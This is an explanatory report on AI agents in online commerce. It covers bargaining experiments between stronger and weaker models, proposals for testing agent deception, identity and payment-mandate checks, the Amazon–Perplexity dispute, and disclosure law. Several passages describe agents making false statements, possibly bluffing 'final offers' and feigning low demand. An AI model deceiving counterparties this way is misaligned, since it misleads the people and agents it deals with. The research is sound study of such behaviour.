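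Knowing that an agent is a program is still only a loose guide to its skill, since ELIZA and the latest models are both programs. The limits on length and speed removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters, but they also made it seem more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale. In the Paris study, the programs with detailed personas also gave answers of about human length, averaging 39 words compared with 38 for people. A program trying to pass as human may therefore have to give up some of its persuasive power, since answering instantly with 300 words more or less identifies it as a program.

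Knowing about an AI's skill at persuasion may not protect people from it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Labels seem to have reduced cooperation in a game where cooperating was beneficial, but to have done little against persuasion, where some caution might be useful. This comparison is tentative because the tasks are very different and the cooperation study is from 2019.

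### From type to intention

The case for asking about intention instead is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take 1,000 sellers, of whom 100 are dishonest, and suppose that the buyer always learns correctly whether he is dealing with a person or a program. (The figures are invented.)

| | Programs rare among honest sellers | Programs common among all sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest sellers using programs | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
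| Honest sellers using programs | 45 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| Chance that a program's principal is dishonest | 57% | 11% |
| Chance that a seller without a program is dishonest | 4% | 5% |

In the first market, learning that a seller uses a program raises the risk that the seller is dishonest from 10 per cent to 57, so the label is a good warning. In the second, it raises the risk only to 11 per cent, and a buyer who refused to deal with programs would turn away 720 honest sellers to avoid 90 dishonest ones. The label's value depends on how much more often dishonest sellers use programs than honest ones do, and that ratio falls from 12 in the first market to a little over 1 in the second.

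Real markets seem to be moving towards the second column, although nobody appears to have measured the shares. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that both political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations. The same model can also serve either kind of principal, since an honest sales agent and a dishonest one may differ only in a few lines of instructions.

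*RogueAI* (2026) turns this argument into a new version of Turing's game. A person sees two language models in dialogue, knows that both are machines, and has to identify which one has instructions to deceive within a set scenario. The person therefore has to detect only a difference in instructions, rather than a difference between human and machine.

This proposal is difficult to apply because a counterparty's intentions are much harder to check than whether it is a person or a program. The card buyers knew exactly what the seller stood to gain and still did little better than chance. Buyers don't get better at reading a counterparty's plans by no longer asking whether it is a program.

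### What identity is still good for

Knowing a seller's identity can protect a buyer even if it reveals nothing about her intentions. If he knows which person or firm is behind the listing, he can demand his money back, complain or sue after being cheated. A seller who expects this has less reason to cheat.

Reputation depends on identity too. Programs make it easier to abandon a bad record, as some eBay users did, since one principal can run a large number of accounts and keep up a conversation on each. A marketplace that can establish that every account belongs to a different person makes a ruined reputation more expensive to replace, even if it can't tell which of those people are honest. (Disclosure laws and identity credentials are two ways of attempting this.)

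The warning about skill also has some value if the buyer acts on it before the conversation starts. He could set his highest price, or decide to check the two or three claims that matter and disregard the other thirty. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that a marketplace could help by limiting the length and speed of messages. Nobody seems to have tested whether that would protect buyers from false claims as well as from persuasive ones.

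Accountability and reputation depend more on knowing the principal than on knowing whether a person or a program writes the messages. A program with a known owner may be a safer counterparty than an anonymous person, who could be acting for somebody else. When the TaskRabbit worker solved the first CAPTCHA, the result correctly indicated to the website that a person had solved it, but did not show who had hired him.

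## Bargaining experiments between stronger and weaker AI agents

When a buyer and a seller both use AI agents to bargain for them, the capability gap that matters is between the agents. Several experiments have paired stronger and weaker language models in these negotiations. They mostly measure prices, so they can show whether the stronger model gets the better deal, which is a separate question from whether it deceives anyone.

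### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the experiment closest to a real market. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted to negotiate. Each employee then got an agent with instructions based on the interview. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack messaging system, and no person could step in.

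Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference, and they learned which market was real only after completing a survey. The real market was one of the all-Opus ones. Its agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

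The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
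| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price estimates compare the same item across markets. The median price was $12, so the better model was worth about a fifth of the price of a typical item, whether it was buying or selling. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average.

An Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer got $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. This $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 difference for the buyer's model in the item-by-item comparison. Part of it may come from which items were on sale, because the plain averages don't hold the item constant. Opus sellers may also do especially well against weak buyers, but these two averages aren't enough to separate the explanations.

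Anthropic acknowledges that the completed trades were not a random sample. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, the estimates would overstate how much better they bargained. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company, trading cheap belongings with colleagues they would meet afterwards. Most online shopping is at fixed prices, as Practical Ecommerce points out, so the results may apply mainly to second-hand markets and business purchasing.

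Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and the $6 difference was no longer significant after adjusting for those higher asking prices. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers did not pay less.

### The disadvantage that users didn't notice

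Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

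This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a survey of this size could miss a modest difference in opinion. The fairness scale could also hide a difference if it ran from favoring the seller to favoring the buyer, because deals unfair to Haiku sellers and deals unfair to Haiku buyers would then cancel out in the average. The satisfaction ratings don't have this second problem, and they showed no significant difference either.

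Participants could easily have missed the difference. They averaged between five and six deals per market, so at about $2.50 a deal, Haiku cost each of its users roughly $10 to $15 in worse prices. They saw the results of all four markets before answering, but the loss was spread over several small purchases and sales, and $14 for a second-hand lamp looks about as fair as $12. They also had no reason to look for a difference between agents. Even when people can choose their help, they may not choose the most profitable kind. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), another experiment on AI help in negotiation, discusses why users preferred an arrangement that let them override a superior system.

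The Haiku users didn't know they had the weaker model because Anthropic had kept the assignment secret, not because an Opus agent had misled them. A disadvantage can therefore go unnoticed without the stronger agent deceiving anyone.

### Bargaining strength and model size

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested a wider range of models in simulated sales of cars, electronics and property. Both agents know the retail price, but only the seller knows the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer has a budget, set at one of five levels. Bargaining strength is measured by the price reduction rate:

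PRR = (retail price − final price) / retail price

A strong buyer achieves a high rate, and a strong seller keeps it low. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over 50 products. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest overall, and the company's much older GPT-3.5 was the weakest.

To test the effect of size, Zhu and colleagues used six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and conceded less as sellers, both against one another and against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers in the study. Size predicted bargaining performance less well across different model families, where its correlation with a combined bargaining score was 0.53, compared with 0.93 for a general knowledge test and 0.87 for a mathematics test. These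 correlations are based on only a few models.

The seller's model affected the average reduction much more than the buyer's did. The reduction varied by 14.9 percentage points between sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points between the best and worst buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller. The table covers 39 negotiations that every listed pairing completed, with two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as the baseline.

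| Buyer | Seller | Average reduction | Average payment compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

The list price may explain some of this asymmetry. A buyer whose strong agent would have got 6 per cent off can lose only that discount by using a weak one, unless the weak agent pays more than the retail price. A seller can be pushed down to cost. Weak sellers also seem to cut their prices for almost any buyer, which would explain why the choice of buyer made so little difference when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

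The 14 per cent is a fall in price, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost earnings, and the fall in profit can be far larger. One car in their data has a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. A 6.1 per cent price cut leaves the seller a profit of about $3,750, while a 17.35 per cent cut leaves about $715.

An agent that holds out for a higher margin can leave its principal worse off by losing sales. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit margin per sale but completed few sales, while GPT-4.1 had good margins, completed more sales, and earned 13 times as much in total as GPT-3.5.

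### When the stronger model holds out longer

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reverses the information gap in a supply-chain study. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The prompt gives each agent a discount factor for delay, and each knows the other's. A $100 profit agreed in the third round counts as $81 with a factor of 0.9, but only $16 with a factor of 0.4.

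The study ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In one part, it paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini.

| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share of the joint profit | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 2.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 2.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 2.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 2.43 |

Against the same counterparty, GPT-5.2 does better than GPT-5-mini in both roles. The seller's model again matters more. Depending on the counterparty's model, upgrading the seller lowers the buyer's share by 6.7 or 14.4 points, while upgrading the buyer raises it by 2.7 or 10.4. The seller has no secret cost here and the goods have no list price, so neither can fully explain why the seller's model matters more. In Project Deal, the two effects were nearly equal.

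Liang and Xu attribute the stronger model's advantage to its willingness to wait. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, bargaining lasted 0.43 rounds longer than when the roles were reversed, and the seller earned $931 instead of $680. But this comparison changes the buyer as well as the seller. With GPT-5-mini as the buyer in both cases, GPT-5.2 needed only 0.03 more rounds than GPT-5-mini to sell, yet it got a clearly larger share. And GPT-5.2 got its best result as a buyer in the shortest negotiations. Waiting probably explains part of its advantage as a seller, but not its advantage in general.

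The patience set in an agent's prompt affected the split of profit more than the choice of model did. When the nine models each bargained with a copy of themselves, buyers got 71 per cent of the profit if only the buyer was patient and 40 per cent if only the seller was. The factors varied in the experiment explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in the split, and patience accounted for 90 per cent of that explained portion. By contrast, the hard-bargaining instructions in Project Deal had no measurable effect. One possible reason for the difference is that Liang and Xu told each agent how patient the other was.

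When models from different providers bargained, rank did not reliably predict which one would win. The next table shows the average share that each provider's top model kept against the other two.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 60% | 27% |

All three models were good at finding profitable deals, capturing 98 to 100 per cent of the possible joint profit when they played against themselves. But Qwen3-Max was a very weak seller. When it played both sides, the buyer took 91 per cent of the profit, so an unequal split is not proof of unequal capability. The study did not pair one provider's top model with another's smaller model, so it doesn't show directly that a lower-ranked model can beat a higher-ranked one.

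For someone facing such an agent, knowing which model it runs on could be more useful than judging its intentions, because an honest agent that bargains better will also cost him money. But the model's name helps only if he knows how that model performs against his own in the same role, and he can't learn that from a general ranking.

Stronger models than those in all three studies have since come out, so the exact gaps are dated, but models still differ in bargaining. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tested 18 models as shop managers dealing with suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81 per cent of the available bargaining range and Kimi K2.6 kept 60 per cent. The choice of model made about four times as much difference as the supplier's style of behaviour.

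### Better prices without deception

None of these designs shows that the stronger agent profited by giving the weaker one a false belief. Patience, anchoring or better arithmetic could have produced the same prices.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026) links quick settlements to poor terms, so an agent may get a better deal by waiting, without misleading anyone. In one set of negotiations, Doubao 2.0 Pro settled after 2.1 rounds with a surplus score of 0.55, while Claude Opus 4.6 took 4.4 rounds and scored at least 0.75.

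The opening offer tends to pull the final price towards it, an effect called anchoring. In Project Deal, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same stone and came down to $35. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that opening offers largely determined the final terms in negotiations between language models. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that most models relied on anchoring, justification and gradual concessions, with little regard for who held the stronger position.

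Liang and Xu describe a seller that lost $450 through an arithmetic error. It offered 45 units for $900 and assured the buyer that this covered its costs of $1,350. The buyer had done nothing to cause this false belief. Among the weakest models from each provider, 19 per cent of agreements lost money for one side, compared with none among the top models.

Weaker agents also give away useful information. Zhu and colleagues found that sellers often asked buyers for their budget early on, and many buyers revealed it even though they had been told not to unless necessary. Sellers then aimed for that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price even though they knew what it was. A seller who can tell which customers are credulous does similar harm, but here buyers can overpay without believing anything false.

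Some evidence suggests that current models are not very good at the reasoning strategic deception requires. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, agents that were told the other side's preferences represented them accurately but did not reliably use them to get better deals. The feigning buyer in the fruit market profited by turning such knowledge into a better deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), the better-informed side got the smaller share in all five models tested. Agents may still try to deceive and fail to profit from it.

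Agents in these markets do make false statements. One Project Deal agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, wrote that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. It's unclear whether this counts as a lie. The outing was free, so the statement didn't get anyone a better price.

Prices can't rule out deception either. The seller in the supply-chain game has no private information about costs, demand or patience, so if GPT-5.2 deceived anyone as a seller, it was probably about its intentions, for instance by calling an offer final when it was prepared to improve it. A high-demand buyer can also masquerade as a low-demand one to get a lower price. A language model used to classify buyers' turns found this kind of imitation in an average of 14 per cent of high-demand buyers' turns, compared with 1 per cent for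 low-demand buyers. High-demand buyers also ordered about 7 per cent less than the most profitable quantity, though Liang and Xu caution that this alone doesn't establish imitation. They examine deceptive tactics in an appendix, but attribute GPT-5.2's larger share to delay.

### What a test of deception would have to record

To separate deception from other bargaining advantages, an experiment would need to record

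- the private fact at issue, such as the seller's true cost,
- what the stronger agent believed about it before sending a message,
- the message or action itself,
- what the weaker agent believed before and after, and
- what the weaker agent would have agreed to if the message had been truthful.

It is nearly impossible to observe how a negotiation between people would have gone if a deceptive message had been truthful, because people can't forget a conversation and have it again. With AI agents, researchers can save the negotiation just before the deceptive message, substitute a truthful one, and run the rest many times.

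Suppose a strong seller's item cost $40, it claims that the cost was $60, and the buyer pays $70. With a truthful message from the same seller, the price averages $62. A weaker seller that tells the truth gets $58. The strong seller's advantage is then $12, of which $8 comes from the false claim and $4 from bargaining better. A study that recorded only the prices of $70 and $58 could not tell the two apart. (The figures are invented.)

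Some experiments already record parts of this. Liang and Xu's agents write down their private reasoning, and sellers also state their beliefs about the buyer's demand. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market and logs each item's true condition along with the agents' messages and actions. It can replace the model behind 20 of its 100 agents without changing their personas, stock or trading histories. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes an annotated example of a false claim about costs. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its choices, so Sahbane and colleagues' behavioural test of belief would be a useful check.

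Facts about the goods cannot show whether a seller's claim about its intentions, such as "this is my final offer", was true. Researchers would have to establish the lowest price the seller was prepared to accept when it made the claim. They could also replay the negotiation from that point, have the buyer refuse, and measure how often the seller makes a better offer.

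## How online commerce checks identity and intention

Researchers can rerun a simulated negotiation to find out whether a "final offer" was final. A marketplace can't rerun a sale, so it has to rely on checks at the time and remedies afterwards. Some checks establish a counterparty's type, such as whether it is a person or a particular company's program. Others establish an agent's *authority*, meaning what its principal has permitted it to do. Checks and remedies that deal with conduct come closest to addressing intention.

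| Measure | What it can establish | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs and bot detection | Whether a visitor is probably a program | Type |
| Personhood credential | That a distinct person holds the account | Type |
| Registered agent's signature | Which company's agent sent a request | Type |
| Signed purchase mandate | What the buyer permitted the agent to buy | Authority |
| Transaction monitoring | Whether a payment resembles earlier frauds | Intention, by inference |
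| Reputation | How the account treated earlier partners | Intention, by inference |
| Escrow and refunds | Little about the seller's plans | Intention, by making cheating less profitable |

### Checks on identity

The oldest checks try to detect automated programs. Besides using CAPTCHAs, websites check mouse movements, typing speed or network addresses. A browser also sends a *user-agent string*, a line of text that names the browser and its version, but any program can send another program's string. These methods treat automation as a warning sign, which works less well once honest buyers use programs to shop for them.

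*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a proof of personhood in which a trusted issuer gives each person at most one credential. The holder could then prove to a website that an account belongs to a real person without revealing who they are. This would make extra accounts harder to get, but it wouldn't show that the holder is typing the messages. People can lend or sell credentials, just as the TaskRabbit worker solved a CAPTCHA for a program.

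A third approach is to register the programs. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, approved shopping agents sign their requests cryptographically so that merchants can tell them from other automated traffic. A valid signature shows which agent sent a request, but makers can choose not to register their agents, so an unsigned request could come from either a person or an unregistered program.

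### Amazon and the undeclared shopper

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows why a maker might not want its agent to identify itself. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop through a customer's Amazon account. In Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. The letter alleges that Amazon detected the agent in August 2025 and restricted its access, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the restriction. Perplexity's public reply, *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025), argued that an assistant acting for a customer has the customer's permissions. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

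Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against computer fraud. A district court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted it on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots on the customer's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Those servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's, so the court found that it was the customer who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.

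The court assessed only Amazon's chances of success and did not decide the case. It left open claims based on contract or tort, and said the result might differ for an agent that had more autonomy or communicated more directly with a website's servers. It was also unpersuaded by Amazon's evidence of harm, which included the argument that the assistant might not choose the best price or product. The court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that a further attempt by Amazon to restore the ban failed on 10 September.

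Amazon then changed its approach. On the evening of 20 September it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, and the next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Both moves rely on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also objected that shopping agents bypass its personalised pages, which is more a commercial concern than a worry about fraud.

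Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, that a judge had trimmed the amended complaint against Perplexity but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The way the assistant connects on a phone may matter, because the appeals court's reasoning depended on messages passing through the customer's own computer.

If Amazon's account is right, Comet's assistant misrepresented its type by passing as an ordinary browser with a person using it. The buyers' intention to pay doesn't seem to be in dispute. Perplexity had a reason not to declare the agent, because Amazon could then have excluded it. Truthfully labelled bots also received less cooperation in the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues. A disclosure rule will be hard to enforce if stores mainly use it to turn declared agents away.

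### A purchase mandate, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) checks whether an agent is authorized to make a purchase. *Agents of Commerce* describes an early version that used three signed documents, covering the buyer's intent, the cart and the payment. Version 0.2 of the specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, uses two kinds of signed permission, called *mandates*. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either can be open, setting limits, or closed, referring to one particular purchase.

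Suppose the laptop buyer wants his agent to find a certain model for at most $500 while he is at work.

1. The agent drafts open mandates with these limits. They include the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent, and should expire as soon as is practical.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code instead of a language model, shows the buyer the limits, and he signs.
3. The agent finds a laptop for $480. The seller's system signs a record of the proposed sale and sends it to the agent.
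4. The agent prepares closed mandates for this sale and signs them with its own key. They include a *hash* of the seller's record, a short code computed from the text that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a word.
5. The credential provider, which could be a digital wallet, checks the payment against the buyer's limits and releases a credential for paying.
6. The seller's system checks that the hash matches its record and that the sale meets the buyer's limits. Its payment processor checks that the credential covers this sale and takes the money.
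7. The seller's system and the processor return signed receipts.

If the buyer is present, he sees the actual purchase and signs the closed mandates himself.

Ordinary code must carry out all these checks, because the specification treats any agent run by a language model as a potential attacker. This helps a buyer whose agent is weaker than the seller's. A persuasive seller might get the agent to agree to $600, but the credential provider should still refuse the payment. The agent must also show each verifier only the limits it needs, so the buyer's budget is less likely to leak through the checks. The agent can still disclose the budget earlier, while haggling, as many of the buyers in Zhu and colleagues' simulations did.

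The mandate limits how much a buyer can lose by having a weaker agent, but it gives much less protection below $500. An agent that pays $480 for a laptop that a better agent could have got for $420 has still acted within its authority.

Suppose the laptop's battery is failing, but the seller has signed a record that reads "battery sound". Every check still succeeds, because the signature is real, the hash matches and the price is within the limit. The specification makes the merchant responsible for the integrity of its inventory and pricing, but no step compares the description with the goods. The specification also leaves catalogues and the rest of the shopping process to other protocols, though a seller would do most of her persuading there. A valid mandate proves what the buyer authorised, but not that the seller has told the truth or intends to post the laptop.

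According to its overview, AP2 is meant to verify that a user authorized an agent to make a purchase, assure the merchant that the agent's request reflects what the user wanted, and establish who is accountable when a transaction goes wrong. AP2 uses "intent" to mean the buyer's instructions, but a buyer worried about deception needs to know the seller's plans.

The records are more useful after a dishonest sale than before it. The seller can't plausibly deny having written "battery sound", and anyone handling the dispute can recompute the hash to confirm that the text is unchanged. Someone still has to examine the battery, and the specification doesn't say how to resolve a dispute. It also gives no figures on fraud or losses, so the argument for it is based on its design.

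Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, likewise combines agent registration with payment controls. A registered agent pays with a token instead of the card number, and Mastercard can tie the token to that agent and to the permissions the cardholder gave. The launch announcements for this scheme and Visa's mainly described how they would work, rather than giving evidence that they reduce deception.

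### Making dishonest plans less profitable

An escrow service holds the buyer's money and releases it once an agreed condition is met, so it doesn't need to know whether the seller plans to cheat. If a seller values her laptop at $300 and the price is $480, she gains $180 from the sale, but only if the condition is met.

| | Seller posts the laptop | Seller keeps the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays in advance | Gains $180 | Gains $480 |
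| Escrow releases the money on delivery | Gains $180 | Gains nothing |

Escrow makes posting the laptop the better choice, even for a seller who would otherwise have kept it. But if the escrow service releases the money as soon as the parcel arrives, the seller can still post a laptop with a failing battery. An inspection period would guard against this, but it would also give a dishonest buyer time to claim that the laptop was faulty or to return a different one.

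Refunds work in a similar way after payment. A marketplace that repays buyers when goods are missing or badly described, and recovers the money from sellers, removes much of the profit from lying. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues studied eBay's introduction of a buyer guarantee in *Reputation and Regulations* (2016) and found that sellers' quality improved, low-quality sellers left at a higher rate, and the extra price buyers paid to sellers with a reputation badge fell. They estimated that the guarantee raised total welfare by 2.9 per cent. That estimate depends partly on their economic model, but it draws on real transactions, and the new agent schemes have no comparable evidence.

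Jin and Kato's purchases on eBay also provide some evidence that a seller's reputation helps predict whether the seller will send a genuine card, but not what condition the card will be in. A guarantee can cover some of the faults that ratings don't predict if the buyer discovers them in time, but a laptop battery may fail so slowly that the guarantee expires before the buyer notices.

Transaction monitoring checks for signs of dishonesty while a sale is under way. A payment company might compare the amount, device, delivery address and speed of a purchase with those of past frauds, then block the payment or ask for more proof. Like the anomaly tests in simulated games, this requires a record of normal behaviour but not a model of the fraudster's reasoning. Shopping agents may change what counts as normal, since a legitimate agent that opens fifty listings in a minute can resemble the automated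 abuse the system was trained to stop.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when dishonest counterparties are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of counterparties are dishonest, and a screen catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 counterparties, it would flag 95 dishonest ones and 495 honest ones, so about 84 per cent of its flags would be false alarms.

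| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged counterparties are malicious, or about 16 per cent. By Bayes' rule,

P(malicious | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

The screen is still informative. A flagged counterparty has a 16 per cent chance of being malicious, up from 1 per cent before screening, while one that passes has about a 1 in 1,900 chance.

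The right response to a flag depends on the costs. A buyer who gains $20 from an honest sale and loses $480 in a fraud should refuse any deal with more than a 4 per cent risk of fraud, so he should avoid a flagged seller. But a marketplace that expelled everyone it flagged would lose about five honest sellers for every malicious one. It would often do better to use a milder response, such as holding a flagged seller's payments until the buyer has inspected the goods.

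Running a second screen on the flagged counterparties can help. If it had the same accuracy as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would flag about 90 of the 95 malicious counterparties but only about 25 of the 495 honest ones, so 78 per cent of those flagged twice would be malicious. In practice the mistakes are probably related, since both screens may flag an honest new seller with an unusual pattern of sales.

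The calculation also assumes that malicious counterparties don't adapt. If they learned enough about the first screen to halve its detection rate, to about 48 per cent, honest sellers would still set off as many false alarms as before, and less than 9 per cent of flagged counterparties would be malicious.

### Scammers have false alarms too

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, applied similar reasoning to fraudsters in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012). Sending a million emails costs a scammer almost nothing, but handling each reply takes work, and most people who reply to a believable story are false positives who will become suspicious before they pay. An absurd story about a foreign fortune puts most of these people off. Those who still reply are more likely to be credulous enough to pay.

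Suppose that 100 people in a million would eventually pay $2,000 each. (The figures are invented.)

| | Believable story | Absurd story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who would pay | 90 | 60 |
| Other replies | 10,000 | 500 |
| Profit if each reply costs $20 to handle | −$21,800 | $108,800 |
| Profit if each reply costs $0.10 to handle | $179,000 | $119,900 |

At $20 a reply, the scammer does better with the absurd story, even though it loses a third of the potential victims. The scammer doesn't need to work out who is credulous, because the victims identify themselves by answering. The email isn't meant to convince sophisticated readers, who may find it laughable and conclude that scammers are stupid.

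Herley models why such emails could be profitable but does not measure scammers' earnings. The argument also depends on replies being expensive to handle. If a language model can conduct each conversation for ten cents, the believable story becomes more profitable than the implausible one, as the last row shows. Scams might then become less crude, and wary people would lose some of the protection that implausible stories have given them.

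### What the law requires

Since July 2019, section 17941 of California's Business and Professions Code has prohibited using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. Users who clearly and conspicuously disclose that the account is a bot are not liable under this section.

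The law therefore applies only when someone hides that a bot is a bot and intends to deceive the buyer about the content of its messages. It may not cover a bot that poses as a person but describes a laptop accurately. It also doesn't cover a bot that discloses that it is a bot and then lies about the battery, though ordinary consumer protection law would still apply.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is closer to a pure rule about type. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not anyone intends to deceive, and a system that meets it may still make false claims.

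Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. Because the effect is enough, a regulator doesn't always have to prove that somebody planned the distortion. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

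Article 5 is narrower than Sobel's definition of deception because it requires significant harm. A buyer who overpays $26 for a laptop has probably not suffered such harm, even if a program deceived him. Article 5 also protects people's decisions, and Article 50 covers systems that interact directly with people, so neither clearly applies when a seller's program misleads a buyer's program and no person reads the messages.

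In the US, the INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, also requires large marketplaces to verify the bank, tax and contact details of third-party sellers who make at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over a twelve-month period. Only new or unused goods count towards those totals, so a dealer who sells 400 used laptops a year could fall outside the rule. Verification makes it easier to trace a seller who cheats, but it doesn't check whether sellers describe their goods truthfully.

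### When both sides send agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government and published in August, sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. The tiers give a way to organise the answer to who can stop deceptive bargaining between two companies' agents. Suppose a seller's agent claims that an item cost $60 when it cost $40. The last column applies the tiers to that claim as an illustration and does not list the framework's own controls.

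| Tier | Who governs the agents | Possible response to the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs all of them | Compare the claim with its own accounts and correct the agent |
| Federated | Several organisations share agreed rules | Have the marketplace keep the messages, audit cost claims and penalise false ones |
| Open | No central authority | Set a price limit, ignore unverified claims and use public identity and payment systems |

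In the first tier, the organisation can inspect both agents' records, so it doesn't have to infer what they know from their messages. In the second tier, a company can't inspect its counterparty's records, and Reid and colleagues expect new failures from misaligned incentives. The buyer's company could ask for an audit rule before joining the marketplace but couldn't impose one alone. In the third tier, effective controls depend more on shared infrastructure and collective action, which a single buyer can use but can't create.

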